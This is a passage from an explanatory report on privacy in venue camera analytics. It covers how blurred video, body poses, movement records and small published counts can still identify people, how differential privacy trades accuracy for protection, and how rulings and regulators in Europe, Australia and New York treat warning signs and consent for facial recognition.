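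The fine is therefore weaker evidence against central storage than the Linate decision, because it was imposed for a poor assessment and not for the database itself. In its 25 November 2025 statement, Aena said that it had carried out assessments before the programmes began, that no passenger data had leaked and that it would challenge the fine in court. It also said it wanted to restart biometric boarding as soon as possible.

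## What blurred video, body poses, movement records and counts give away

A venue can avoid the risks of a template database by keeping less revealing data. Some operators blur or redraw the people in their stored video, and others keep only body poses, records of where people walked, or counts. They often describe such data as anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to data that nobody can connect to a person, so an operator in Europe can keep its data indefinitely if it really is anonymous.

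### Blurred and redrawn bodies

Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, pixelation replaces each small square of the image with one colour, and masking paints over a person's outline. All three need little computing power, but they hide less than they seem to. An attacker can pixelate photographs of the people he suspects in the same way and look for the closest match, without restoring the original image.

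Abdulaziz, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2025), in *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection*, compared eleven ways of hiding people. They trained software on about 7,000 unaltered pictures to recognise 18 traits, including age, skin colour, disability and type of clothing, and then tested it on pictures altered by each method. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.50 to 0.55 against methods that distort the whole picture and 0.55 to 0.59 against methods that blur, mask or scramble only the person. It did best, at 0.59 to 0.65, against a group that included pixelation and avatars, partly because the avatars did not always cover the body underneath.

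Masking removes the body completely, but the software could still use the background to guess clothing, such as sportswear from a basketball arena and medical scrubs from hospital beds. A person masked as a grey shape is just as easy to identify if they stand behind the same fish counter every morning. The test measured only whether software could guess traits, so it does not show how often an attacker could identify somebody.

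A more ambitious method replaces the whole person with an invented one. Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026) note in *StablePrivacy* that most research deals with faces, although people also recognise one another by clothes, hair and build. Their program finds each person's outline and pose in a video and adds heavy random noise to the frame. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns the noise into a new person in the same pose, and the program then restores the original background. It also reuses some calculations from the previous frame so that the invented person looks the same throughout the clip.

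The method redraws video for use in training other software, and a second, lightly altered copy of the original frame guides the drawing. A model trained on the redrawn video to recognise people across cameras scored 40.5 out of 100 when the copy guided the drawing and 21.1 when it did not. But the copy also carries over some of the original clothing's type and colour, which would expose somebody who dresses unlike everyone else, such as the only person in a yellow coat.

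A person's gait, or way of walking, also survives, because the invented person copies the original pose in every frame. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this by having a gait-recognition program, which works from the outline of a moving body, search for the closest match to clips of pedestrians. Its first choice was the right person 24.7% of the time with unaltered clips and 13.0% with redrawn ones. The accuracy of a second version, trained on other data, fell from 22.4% to 12.8%.

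The program was not very good at identifying these pedestrians even before the redrawing, so the redrawing halved a risk that was already modest. The remaining risk is probably higher than 13%, because the researchers assumed an attacker who uses ready-made software and does not adapt it to redrawn video.

#### Willesden Green

Blurring protects people only while the operator leaves it on. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, tested video analysis at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023. Software analysed pictures from the station's 20-year-old cameras and raised alerts about people on the track, wheelchair users, unattended bags, fare dodging and other events. According to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, the initial design rules included blurring all faces, keeping pictures for 14 days and not using facial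 recognition.

Fare evasion produced more than 26,000 of the trial's 44,000 alerts, sometimes over 300 in a day. TfL had planned for its revenue staff to acknowledge each one, but there were so many that it set the system to acknowledge them automatically. The software also flagged parents going through the gates with their children, until TfL made it ignore people shorter than the gate.

Towards the end of the first six months, TfL extended the trial for another six and asked for new functions. It wanted to unblur the faces of fare evaders, link incidents that involved the same person, and keep pictures of repeat offenders for more than 14 days. It updated its privacy impact assessment to match. The process relied on station staff to report repeat offenders, but they sent in only a few reports, and TfL could not build a case against anyone.

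The cameras captured every face throughout the trial, so passengers' anonymity depended on a blurring rule that TfL could change, and TfL did change it to act against fare evasion. Some passengers would support this use of the cameras, since fare evasion is a crime.

#### Trento

The northern Italian city of Trento used anonymisation that was too weak from the start in two EU-funded research projects, MARVEL and PROTECTOR. The projects collected video and sound from cameras and microphones in public places. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, says they aimed to develop technology to detect crime. PROTECTOR was about the security of places of worship, so identifying someone in its data could reveal their religion.

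Italy's Garante ruled on 11 January 2024 that the processing was unlawful, as Caso (2024) explains in *Verso una città smart e dispotica*. It fined Trento €50,000 and ordered the city to delete the data from both projects. Trento was the first local authority in Italy to receive such a penalty over AI, according to Rappler.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that Trento's anonymisation was not enough to prevent re-identification. This comes from a councillor's written question to the mayor, Comune di Trento's *Attuazione del provvedimento del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* (2025), so it is a politician's summary of the ruling. Data that is not properly anonymised counts as personal data, and the operator needs a legal basis for everything it has done with it.

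### Body poses

An operator can delete the raw images and store only body poses, which are stick figures made from the positions of people's joints. With 25 joints and three coordinates for each, each person's pose takes 75 numbers a frame. These are enough to tell whether a woman has fallen or is reaching for a shelf, but they also record her body proportions and how she moves.

In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) measured how well poses identify people, using depth-camera recordings of 40 people performing set actions in a laboratory. The attacker in their test has labelled recordings of all 40 people and trains a neural network on them to name the person in each new clip. With unaltered poses, the network was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

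Carr and colleagues then built an anonymiser, a program that alters the poses before anyone else receives them. For each frame, it uses the person's movements so far to calculate a shift for every joint. They trained it to make people harder to identify while keeping their actions recognisable. The shifts average about 21 centimetres per joint.

The table shows how often three attackers named the right person.

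| Attacker | Unaltered poses | Altered poses |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on unaltered poses | 75.4% | 10.4% |
| The same network, retrained on altered poses | 75.4% | 43.4% |
| The strongest network, retrained on altered poses | 72.8% | 49.3% |

An attacker who gets hold of the anonymiser can run his own recordings through it and train on the output to learn which signs of identity survive. This raises his success rate from 10.4% to between 40% and 50%, though a supplier may be tempted to advertise the lower figure. Carr and colleagues treat this attacker as the main test and write that their program reduces the leak but "does not anonymize".

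The same weakness probably affects the gait figures for redrawn video, since they too come from a program that was not trained on altered data. Few researchers check for it. Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 papers on recognising actions without revealing identity in *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition*, and found that fewer than 10% tested attackers who adapt to the protection.

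#### What the protection costs

Action-recognition software was right 89.1% of the time on unaltered poses. On poses altered by an anonymiser, it was right 83.9% of the time if it had been retrained on altered poses, but only 37.0% if it had learned from unaltered ones. A shop that had bought a finished theft-detection product therefore could not simply add the anonymiser without retraining the product.

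Another approach transfers each person's movements onto somebody else's body, which hides the person's proportions as well. Even a retrained attacker identified the right person only 12.2% of the time. But software retrained on the altered movements recognised just 55.4% of the actions. The method also needs the whole clip before it can start, so it cannot support live alerts.

Protection also varies widely from person to person. Attackers who had not retrained on altered poses hardly ever recognised the typical person, but one of them recognised the most exposed person 43.9% of the time. The same two people were the easiest to identify for 7 of the 12 programs that Carr and colleagues tried. Somebody with an unusual build or walk might therefore get much less protection than the average suggests, and a shop has no way of warning that person.

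#### Forty people and a crowd

The test used a closed group, meaning the attacker knew that every clip showed one of 40 people and had recordings of each, so he only had to pick the most similar. In a station, he would also have to work out whether he had any recordings of the passer-by.

A larger group also produces more false matches, just as a longer watchlist does. If one comparison in 100 gives a false match, each clip would produce an average of 0.4 false matches among the other 39 people in the laboratory group. Among 10,000 passengers it would produce about 100, and the right person would be hard to pick out.

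Laboratory conditions also helped the attacker. Each clip contained one clear skeleton, while a ceiling camera in a shop films people half hidden behind trolleys. The recordings used for training and testing differed in camera angle, so the test gives little evidence of how well the attack would work on somebody filmed a month later in different shoes.

Still, a large group does not protect people by itself. Carr and colleagues cite a study that identified 55,541 users of virtual-reality headsets with 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of head and hand movements. Headsets measure movement far more precisely than a distant camera does, and the researchers also had earlier recordings of every user. How well an attacker knows the group and how good the data is can matter more than the group's size.

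Supermarket staff are in a similar position to the 40 volunteers, because they are a small, known group and the manager has their rota. If the shop keeps pose records to detect theft, the manager could probably use them to work out which employee was slow at stocking shelves on a given day. Visitors to a large station are at much less risk from pose records, at least with current camera quality.

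### Movement records

A movement record contains a person's positions over time, without a picture or pose. For *A Case Study in Responsible AI-Assisted Video Solutions*, Fereydouni, Ebong and colleagues (2026) collected such records at a public market in the centre of an American city, presumably Charlotte, North Carolina, where most of them work. The study ran for 18 days, from 25 April to 12 May 2025, with one day missing because of an upgrade. Cameras sent video over Wi-Fi to a server in the building, which analysed it and archived no frames.

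The records show that on 2 May, a festival day, half of the people who used the market's seating area stayed for less than about 3.6 minutes. The mean stay was 22 minutes because a few people stayed much longer. More than 60% of the traffic passed through about 30% of the space. The researchers suggest using such figures to plan seating, cleaning and staffing, and to help stalls that few visitors pass.

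For each person it detected, the server stored the following data.

| Stored data | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Type of object | That this was a person |
| Tracking number | Which detections belong to the same person in one camera's view |
| Time, camera number and batch number | When and where the camera saw the person |
| Coordinates of the rectangle around the person | Position in the picture and apparent size |
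| Feature vector | A numerical summary of the person |

Fereydouni and colleagues call these records anonymised and write that they contain no "human-recognizable attributes". Most of the items in them support that claim fairly well. The tracking number means nothing outside the system and resets when the system restarts, so it cannot link a visit on Monday to one on Friday.

The feature vector, by contrast, is meant to re-identify people. The market's system is based on Ancilia, a platform developed at the same university. Danesh Pazho, Neff and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ancilia* that the software computes each vector from a picture of a person and compares vectors from different cameras to find out whether they come from the same person.

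Ancilia makes a vector from a picture only if it detects at least nine points on the body with 60% confidence and the person barely overlaps with anybody else. If several pictures from a 15-frame window qualify, it uses the one with the clearest pose. It does not use facial recognition.

Software can compare these vectors much as it compares face templates. Suppose somebody copies the market's database and has a photograph of a woman taken there that afternoon. He runs the photograph through the network that produced the vectors, which Danesh Pazho and colleagues name in their paper, and searches for the closest matches. The matching records show when she arrived, which stalls she passed and how long she sat down.

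This kind of link is weaker than one based on a face template. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that programs for recognising people across cameras rely on the type and colour of clothing, so most links would last only until the visitor changed her clothes. But a stallholder in a uniform, or a regular in the same distinctive coat, could be traceable for the whole 18 days, so the market's records are not anonymous even though they contain no names. Nobody has published an attack on them, and keeping them on a server in the building limits who could try.

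Fereydouni and colleagues could have removed this risk without changing their published results, by deleting the vectors every evening or never storing them. They measured stays, entries and routes from the rectangles, times and tracking numbers. When the tracker lost somebody and gave them a new number, the researchers rejoined the two tracks by checking whether one began close to where and when the other ended.

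Even without the vectors, a movement record can identify somebody when combined with other information. If a stallholder's card machine records a payment at 12:04 and the record shows only one person at the stall then, the stallholder could trace that customer's path from the entrance to her seat and see which competitors she visited first. A market can make such links harder by storing times to the nearest quarter of an hour or keeping only totals for each zone.

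### Counts and averages

Even totals can expose individuals when the numbers are small. Fereydouni and colleagues published a table of how long people stayed in the market's seating area each day, counting stays of between one minute and two hours. The row for 29 April lists two stays, with a mean of 1,159 seconds and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1,516 seconds, which is enough to work out the length of each stay.

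Call the longer stay *a* and the shorter one *b*. Their mean is 1,159, so

a + b = 2 × 1,159 = 2,318

For two values, the standard deviation is their difference divided by the square root of 2, or about 1.414. That gives

a − b = 1,516 × 1.414 = 2,144

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives a = 2,231 seconds, or about 37 minutes. The shorter stay is b = 87 seconds. (Some software calculates the standard deviation of two values as half their difference, but that would make the shorter stay negative, so the researchers cannot have used it.)

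The table contains no names, and the harm here is almost none. But someone who remembers sitting down for a minute and a half on 29 April can tell from it that the other recorded stay lasted 37 minutes, and may remember whose it was. The researchers left that day out of their charts because it had so few observations, but they kept its row in the table.

Removing only the rows with one or two stays would not be enough, because the table also gives the median. With three stays, the median is the middle one, and the mean and standard deviation then give the other two.

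#### Minimum group sizes

Operators usually deal with this by setting a minimum group size, say ten, and publishing nothing about smaller groups. This would hide the figure for 29 April, and it is easy to explain to visitors and staff.

Readers can sometimes work out a hidden count by subtraction. The market's table lists 1,221 stays over 17 days. If the researchers had removed the row for 29 April but published the total, a reader could have subtracted the other rows, which add up to 1,219, and found that the missing day had two stays. With the overall mean, the reader could also have calculated that day's mean. To prevent this, the operator has to hide a second row or leave out the total.

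Overlapping periods cause the same problem. A dashboard might show 14 visitors between noon and one o'clock and 13 between noon and 12:55. Both figures meet a minimum count of ten, but together they show that one person came in during the last five minutes.

Splitting counts into detailed categories makes small groups more common. The system at Willesden Green raised 59 wheelchair alerts during the trial, including any from staff tests. The station has no lift, so an alert on a particular morning could easily point to one passenger whom the staff know. Kitchener's park sensors also count wheelchairs separately. A minimum group size would hide many of these figures, which planners need when deciding where to build ramps. Publishing monthly totals instead of hourly ones would keep most of their value.

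#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee by adding random noise to published figures. It requires that the result be almost as likely whether or not any one person is in the data, so that nobody can learn much about that person from it. Formally, a random procedure M has this property if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of possible results S and every pair of data sets D and D′ that differ by one person. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller is stronger. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including one more person can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely, or as unlikely, as before.

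For counts, the standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The distribution's scale is the average size of the noise, ignoring the sign, and should equal the most that one person can change the published counts, divided by ε.

Suppose the market publishes one count a day, and each visitor can raise it by one. The noise scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so the published count will be wrong by 2 on average and within 6 of the true count 95% of the time. On 4 May, when the market recorded 180 stays, an error of 6 would hardly matter. On 29 April, the noise would be as large as the count, and a reader could not tell whether two people had sat down or none.

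Suppose the market publishes four counts, for the entrance, the main aisle, the seating area and the exit, and one woman passes all four. She can change the figures by four in total, so keeping ε at 0.5 requires a noise scale of 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8, with errors of up to about 24. If the designer kept the scale at 2, her guarantee would weaken to ε = 2, and her presence could make a result more than seven times as likely.

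Repeated publication weakens the guarantee in the same way. For a regular visitor who adds one to a daily count on each of the study's 17 days, the total ε is 17 × 0.5 = 8.5. Since e^8.5 is almost 5,000, this gives hardly any protection. To keep ε at 0.5 over the whole period, the operator would need to add noise of scale 34 to every daily count, and even the figure of 180 could then be wrong by about 100.

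Averages need more noise than counts. The market's study ignored stays longer than two hours, so one person can add up to 7,200 seconds to the total time. At ε = 0.5, the total needs noise of scale 14,400 seconds. Dividing by 180 stays gives an average error of 80 seconds in a mean of about 25 minutes, which a market manager could accept. With only two stays, as on 29 April, the average error is two hours.

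#### Counting the same person twice

The calculation depends on knowing the largest number of times one person can appear in the counts, which cameras measure poorly. Ul Amin and colleagues describe the two data sets as differing by one record, but one visitor to a market can produce many. The camera at the Japanese coastal site, for example, registered about five detections for every visitor in the official count. Some visitors must have produced more than five, and nobody knows the maximum.

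An operator could enforce a limit by counting each visitor only once, but the software would then have to recognise people when they came back into view. That requires the kind of feature vector that made the market's records linkable. Alternatively, the operator could assume a generous maximum, such as 20 detections per person, and add noise of scale 40. That much noise is negligible at Fukui Station, which has thousands of detections a day, but it would obscure the counts of a small park.

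If a dashboard draws fresh noise each time the page loads, a visitor can reload it 100 times and average the results, which almost eliminates noise of scale 2. To prevent this, the dashboard has to draw the noise once for each figure and reuse it.

Differential privacy is much harder to apply to the video itself. According to Ul Amin and colleagues, action recognition with differential privacy is often less than 70% accurate, compared with about 85% for methods based on body poses. Only 8% of the papers they reviewed used differential privacy. For now, it suits published statistics better than live alerts.

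Adding noise to published figures also does not protect the data that the operator keeps. If the market had published only noisy figures, its server would still have held the tracking numbers, times and feature vectors, and a thief who copied them would not have needed the published table.

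## Signs and notices

Visitors can't see any of the measures described so far, so they learn what a supermarket's cameras do only if the shop tells them. Most shops that do so use a sign at the door and a longer notice elsewhere.

A sign is useful to visitors if they see it before the camera captures their faces, understand that software will analyse the images, and can still do something about it. Signs beside cameras often come too late, because anyone close enough to read one is usually already in the camera's view.

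Madison Square Garden, a New York arena, uses facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms are involved in lawsuits against its parent company. In 2023, guards stopped one of these lawyers at the security check when a New York Times reporter brought the lawyer to a hockey game. The arena's signs about face scanning stood on poles near the metal detectors, according to *Which Stores Are Scanning Your Face?*, WRAL's reprint of the reporter's article. Visitors could read the signs only after buying tickets and travelling to the arena, whereas a notice on the ticket page would have reached them earlier.

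### A short sign and a longer text

Suppose the supermarket's sign is legible from five metres away. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, the woman passes it after about 3.6 seconds. If she reads 250 words a minute, she has time for

5 ÷ 1.4 × 250 ÷ 60 ≈ 15 words

A fifteen-word sign in a shop is too short to explain who runs the camera system, what it is for, how long the shop keeps shoppers' data and how to complain. Layered notice puts the most important facts on a short sign and the rest in a fuller text that shoppers can easily get, such as a leaflet at the service desk or a web page.

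A weak first layer might read like the notice that Bunnings, the Australian hardware chain, put at its entrances: "video surveillance, which may include facial recognition, is utilised". An adequate one for a shop with a watchlist might have its first sentence in letters large enough to read from the car park.

A sign in a shop that uses facial recognition might read: "Cameras here scan your face and compare it with a list of people we have barred for violence or serious theft. Staff check every match. If you are not on the list, we delete your scan within 10 seconds, but we keep ordinary security video for 30 days. If you do not want a scan, you can phone us and we will bring your shopping out to you. You can ask for the full notice or complain at the service desk."

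The first sentence has 14 words, so a customer can read it without stopping. It also tells her that the scan applies to her, whereas "may include facial recognition" leaves her to guess whether the shop uses the software. A chain could hang the "may" sign in every branch, whether or not the branch used facial recognition, so customers couldn't tell which branches did.

Without the sentence about ordinary video, a promise to delete within ten seconds would suggest that the shop kept no picture of her.

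The wording of a sign should depend on what the software does. An advertising screen could carry the sentence "This screen has a camera that guesses your age and sex to choose adverts". The shopping centre would also need a notice at its doors, because the camera has already seen anyone who is reading the screen.

A layered notice does not help if the short layer leaves out what visitors would not expect. Cadillac Fairview hid cameras in the maps in its Canadian shopping centres. It relied on door decals that referred visitors to its privacy policy, which was about 5,000 words long and would take about 20 minutes to read. Shoppers had no reason to look for the policy, because few people expect a map to contain a camera. The Canadian regulators did not accept the decals as adequate notice.

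### The Stockholm ruling

European law gives camera operators little room to delay telling people that they are being recorded. Stockholm's public transport company gave its ticket inspectors body cameras that recorded video and sound throughout each shift and overwrote the footage after a short time unless someone saved it (Pingen, 2026, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*). Sweden's privacy regulator fined the company, partly for giving passengers too little information.

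In its defence, the company argued that filming passengers counted as getting their data from another source rather than from the passengers themselves. The GDPR requires an operator that collects personal data from the person concerned to inform that person at the time, but usually allows up to a month if the data comes from another source.

The EU's highest court disagreed on 18 December 2025. *GDPR* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, states that observing people counts as collecting data directly from them, even if they do nothing and do not know they are being observed. The company therefore had to inform passengers immediately. The case returned to the Swedish court, which has to decide it in line with the judgment.

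The court referred to the EDPB's guidelines on video devices, adopted in January 2020, and said that operators may give notice in layers, with the most important information on a warning sign and the rest in an easily accessible place. The full information includes the operator's identity and contact details, the purpose and legal basis, who receives the data, how long the operator keeps it, and the right to see it or have it erased.

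The judgment concerned body cameras, but its reasoning seems to apply equally to a camera over a shop door, which also observes people directly. The reasoning did not depend on how long the company kept the footage, so a shop that deletes images of faces within seconds would probably still have to inform the people it films.

Immediate notice can come too late to be useful. A passenger who learns about the camera when an inspector stops beside her seat has legally been told on time, but the camera has already filmed her.

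### Bunnings and the Australian rules

Klimt and colleagues report that Bunnings displayed two notices at every entrance and a privacy poster in various places inside its stores. The first version of the notice mentioned only video surveillance, according to Mondaq's *Can my retail business use facial recognition technology*, and the "may include" wording came later.

The Administrative Review Tribunal found even the later version of the notice inadequate, for reasons quoted in National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026). The word "may" did not "positively convey" that Bunnings was collecting sensitive information through facial recognition. The notice also did not tell customers why the company collected their information or what would happen if it did not. The tribunal thought it reasonable to expect more from a company of Bunnings' size and resources, and it counted the possibility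 of a false match as another reason to tell people.

The tribunal let Bunnings scan faces without consent but still required proper notice, so a lawful reason for not getting consent does not excuse an operator from posting a sign.

The OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, built these findings into its guide of 29 July 2026. A general surveillance notice is not enough for facial recognition; at a minimum, the operator must state explicitly where it uses the technology and why. It must also take reasonable steps to tell everyone whose face the cameras capture, including people who match nobody and whose data it deletes immediately. If the details would clutter the sign, the operator can refer visitors to staff or a factsheet. The regulator's shorter *Privacy essentials checklist for considering facial recognition in physical settings* adds that a notice should generally explain the consequences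 of opting out.

The guide also tells operators to consider how they will notify people whose pictures they add to a watchlist, which door signs don't do. Byron Long, the man in Cardiff whom a shop had wrongly listed as a thief, found out when staff told him to leave.

The regulator points out that notifying people can also help the operator, because a thief who knows a shop will recognise him may stay away. If so, a shop loses little by making its signs large, unless it expects them to put off ordinary customers too.

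#### Automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies must also cover some automated decisions. The duty applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to use personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision. One factor to consider, according to the OAIC, is whether access to premises or to essential goods and services is restricted.

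A face match that leads staff to turn someone away from a supermarket could well qualify, even though a person makes the final decision. An advertisement chosen by age probably would not, because the OAIC requires a more than trivial effect. The new information goes in the privacy policy, which few shoppers will read before entering the store.

#### What Bunnings plans in New Zealand

Bunnings' *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a much fuller notice for its New Zealand stores. The company plans large signs at the entrances and smaller ones around the store, in English and te reo Māori, telling customers that the store uses facial recognition, why, and how to find out more. Printed information will be available at the service desk and from door greeters, and a web page and an infographic will explain the system, including how staff check alerts. The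 company will also train staff to answer questions.

The biggest improvement to a sign is an explanation of why the technology is used, because some people's support depends on the purpose. In research that Bunnings commissioned, 74% of customers supported facial recognition for incidents involving weapons, but only 50% supported it for loitering or low-value shoplifting.

The planned signs still leave out what customers can do if they do not want to be scanned. To find out, customers have to follow the pointer to further information.

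### New York's biometric signs

Since July 2021, the New York City Administrative Code (2021) has required any shop, restaurant or place of entertainment that collects customers' biometric identifier information to put a "clear and conspicuous" sign in "plain, simple language" near every customer entrance. These businesses also may not sell the information.

The law covers only characteristics that a business uses to identify someone or help identify them, so a screen that estimates ages or software that flags suspicious movements needs no sign if it identifies nobody. The law's list of places includes shops inside stations but not the stations themselves.

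New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the standard sign. The first version had 35 words and gave two examples of biometric data, eye scans and voiceprints. It did not mention facial recognition, the council's main target, as Schwarz (2021) complained in *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz* on behalf of the New York Civil Liberties Union. He also compared the sign with the hygiene grades that New York restaurants must display, which are colourful and must hang within five feet of the door at about eye level.

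Mahima Arya of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, objected to the plain letter-size sheet and asked for a poster of at least 11 by 17 inches with the word "warning" in red. Her comment was published with the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Biometric Identifier Information*. The rule took effect on 15 January 2022.

#### The Wegmans sign

Signs have since begun to mention facial recognition, but the wording is still confusing. In January 2026 the supermarket chain Wegmans put up signs in Manhattan and Brooklyn stating that it "collects, retains, converts, stores or shares" biometric information. According to Central Current's *Wegmans added facial recognition technology to NYC stores*, the signs add that this information "may include" facial recognition, eye scans and voiceprints.

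Based on the signs, Central Current wrote that Wegmans stores had reportedly started scanning every customer's face, eyes and voice. Wegmans told Gothamist, in *Not just Wegmans*, that it collects no retinal scans or voiceprints and does not share its facial recognition data with third parties. Seven months later, Guerrero (2026), in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*, still summarised the signs as a notice that the company would "collect, store and share" the information, although the signs used "or" rather than "and".

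The journalists had time to study the text, so shoppers walking past probably understood it no better. The sign overstated what Wegmans was doing and did not state the purpose. Closely following the law's list of verbs may be the safest legal choice for the company, but readers cannot tell which of the five possible activities apply.

Other shops have posted more informative signs under the same law. Gothamist found that Westside Market had crossed out the pictures for eye scans and voiceprints in red, which at least told customers that it did not collect them. Macy's gave "asset protection" as its purpose and said it shared biometric data only with law enforcement agencies.

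#### Enforcement

The city does not enforce the law. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Deputy Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told a council committee that his department had written the sign but had no other authority, so enforcement depends on customers suing. The penalty for a missing sign is $500, according to WRAL's reprint, but to claim it, a customer must first find out without the sign that the shop is scanning faces.

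### Whether anyone reads them

The reporter who had gone to Madison Square Garden also spent four hours in 2023 walking through Manhattan looking for the signs. She checked dozens of shops and found signs at Fairway, a grocer, and at Macy's, in addition to those at the arena. Fairway's sign was a sheet of paper taped to a sliding door, which presumably slid aside as customers approached. A security guard she asked at Macy's did not know where the store's two wall signs were.

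She acknowledged that her walk was an informal survey. It also could not measure compliance, because a shop without a sign might not use facial recognition, or might be breaking the law by not posting one. She assumed that shops without signs did not use it.

In January 2026, Gothamist asked nearly 50 large retailers whether they used facial recognition in New York City. Most had not replied by publication, though many, including CVS and Target, said they did not use it. Gothamist concluded that nobody knows how many businesses comply with the city's sign requirement. In Australia in 2022, the consumer group CHOICE had to write to 25 retailers and read their privacy policies to establish that three of them, including Bunnings, were using facial recognition.

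Gothamist's reporters also spoke to shoppers at a Fairway on the Upper West Side, where a letter-size sign hung just above the shopping baskets. None of those interviewed had noticed it. This is a hint that the signs go unread, but it can't be used to estimate how many shoppers miss them, because Gothamist does not give the number of people interviewed and reporters tend to talk to whoever stops.

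These checks did not test whether better signs would work. A shop could find out fairly cheaply by alternating two signs by day, stopping a random sample of customers just inside the door, and asking whether they had seen a notice and what they thought it meant. About 200 customers per sign would normally be enough to detect a rise from 10% noticing to 20%. Asking what the notice meant matters as much as counting who saw it, since the Wegmans sign shows that people can read every word and still misunderstand.

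### When there is no other shop

A clear sign helps people avoid face scanning only if they have somewhere else to go. A shopper in Manhattan who reads the sign before entering and objects can walk to another grocer, because several large chains say they don't scan faces. In a small town where the only supermarket scans faces, she must accept the scan or go without. A commuter whose only station uses face-scanning software has the same choice twice a day.

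The New York Civil Liberties Union objects that Wegmans shoppers now have to submit to face scanning to buy a carton of eggs. This is one reason a sign does not amount to consent. Better wording would not give a choice to a small-town shopper with no other supermarket nearby. The supermarket would have to change its service, for example by leaving one entrance without face scanning or delivering to her at no extra cost.

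## Consent and the choice to refuse

Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, does not accept that people agree to a scan simply by walking past a shop's sign and going in. Under its guide, consent is valid only if the person is adequately informed, agrees voluntarily, agrees to something specific and current, and has the capacity to understand and communicate the decision. A sign alone will not usually meet all four conditions.

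### Why walking past a sign is not consent

A woman who walks past the cameras at a supermarket door has given informed consent only if she noticed the sign and it told her what the software does. Her consent is hardly voluntary if the next supermarket is an hour away. It is not specific if she accepted a check against a list of violent offenders and the shop later uses the same cameras to measure how long she spends in the wine aisle. It may not be current if she read the sign last year and the shop installed new software this year. Her three-year-old, who also walks past the cameras, is too young to consent.

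Entering a shop also does not show whether a customer accepts the scan. Some people who go in do not mind it, some object but need milk, and some never saw the sign.

Implied consent is agreement inferred from a person's behaviour. The OAIC advises organisations generally not to rely on it for sensitive information such as face templates, because misuse of that information can humiliate or otherwise harm people.

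Kmart, an Australian discount chain, displayed a fairly clear notice: "This store has 24-hour CCTV coverage, which includes facial recognition technology." Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, still found no valid consent. In *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (2025), she explains that Kmart had not asked anyone for consent, and that she was not satisfied that its signs implied it.

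### Asking before the scan

#### Enrolment in advance

An operator can get valid consent most easily before people arrive, for instance when they book a ticket or join a gym. A stadium could offer each ticket buyer a choice between an ordinary ticket and entry by facial recognition, with neither selected in advance. A buyer who chose facial recognition would upload a photograph, the stadium would make a template from it, and the gate would compare her face with that template on the day. If she changed her mind, the stadium would delete the template and send her an ordinary ticket.

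If she buys four tickets, though, she can agree only for herself. The stadium has to ask the other three adults separately.

Consent alone is also not enough in Australia. The collection must be reasonably necessary for one of the organisation's activities, and the OAIC does not consider a system necessary just because it is available, cheap or convenient. A gym that could check membership cards just as well might therefore break the law by scanning faces, even if every member had agreed to it.

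#### A lane for volunteers

An opt-in system protects visitors who have not enrolled only if the camera does not scan them. A venue can ensure this with a separate lane where the camera starts only when someone presents a ticket or phone, and a screen blocks its view of the next queue. Milan's Linate airport failed to do this because its gates scanned everyone who walked through. A gate collects the least data if the passenger's own phone supplies the face template, because the gate then compares one face with that template and does not search a database.

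People who refuse also need a reasonable alternative, and the OAIC tells operators to consider whether they can provide one without putting those people at a disadvantage. At an airport, an ordinary lane that takes five minutes longer is probably acceptable, but if it takes forty minutes longer, many passengers will enrol to avoid missing their flights. An airport could gradually create that delay without changing any rule, by moving staff out of the ordinary lane as more passengers enrol.

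#### Opting out

With an opt-out, the operator scans everyone except those who object. The OAIC treats this as a type of implied consent that is appropriate only in very limited circumstances. Opt-outs are also technically flawed, because a camera covering everyone has to scan a person's face to detect that they have refused.

Suppose a shop has 5,000 visitors a day, 250 of whom have opted out of face scanning. To skip those 250, the system has to make a template of each of the 5,000 faces and compare it with stored templates of the people who opted out. It would delete other visitors' templates within seconds, but it has to keep the stored ones. If it recognises 90% of the 250, it will miss 25 people a day and treat them as if they had agreed.

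Opt-outs are even more flawed for an advertising screen that only guesses ages. The screen does not need to recognise anybody, so its owner would have to add facial recognition to identify and exclude people who refuse.

A watchlist can't offer an opt-out at all, because the man whom the shop has barred would be the first to use it.

Some suppliers have tried letting people refuse with a gesture, such as shaking their head at the camera, to avoid keeping a list of people who object. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, rejected this in its 2022 position on "augmented" cameras in public spaces. It said the gesture puts the burden on visitors and makes them display their objection in public. The camera also has to analyse people before it can detect the gesture. The CNIL concluded that operators of many augmented camera systems would need specific authorisation in law because people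 could not effectively object to them.

An opt-out badge has similar drawbacks, though the software could look for the badge before it computed anything from the face. A more reliable way to respect a refusal is to provide an area without the analysis, such as a second entrance, so that the system never has to identify who refused.

### When the law does not require consent

Australian law lets an organisation collect sensitive information without consent in certain cases, and two kinds matter most for shops and other venues.

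In the first, another law requires or authorises the collection. South Australia, for example, requires venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines to use facial recognition to keep out people barred from gambling. According to the OAIC, a law that only required venues to exclude barred gamblers would not be enough, because it would not directly involve facial recognition.

The second covers what the Privacy Act calls "permitted general situations". Two of them apply to crime:

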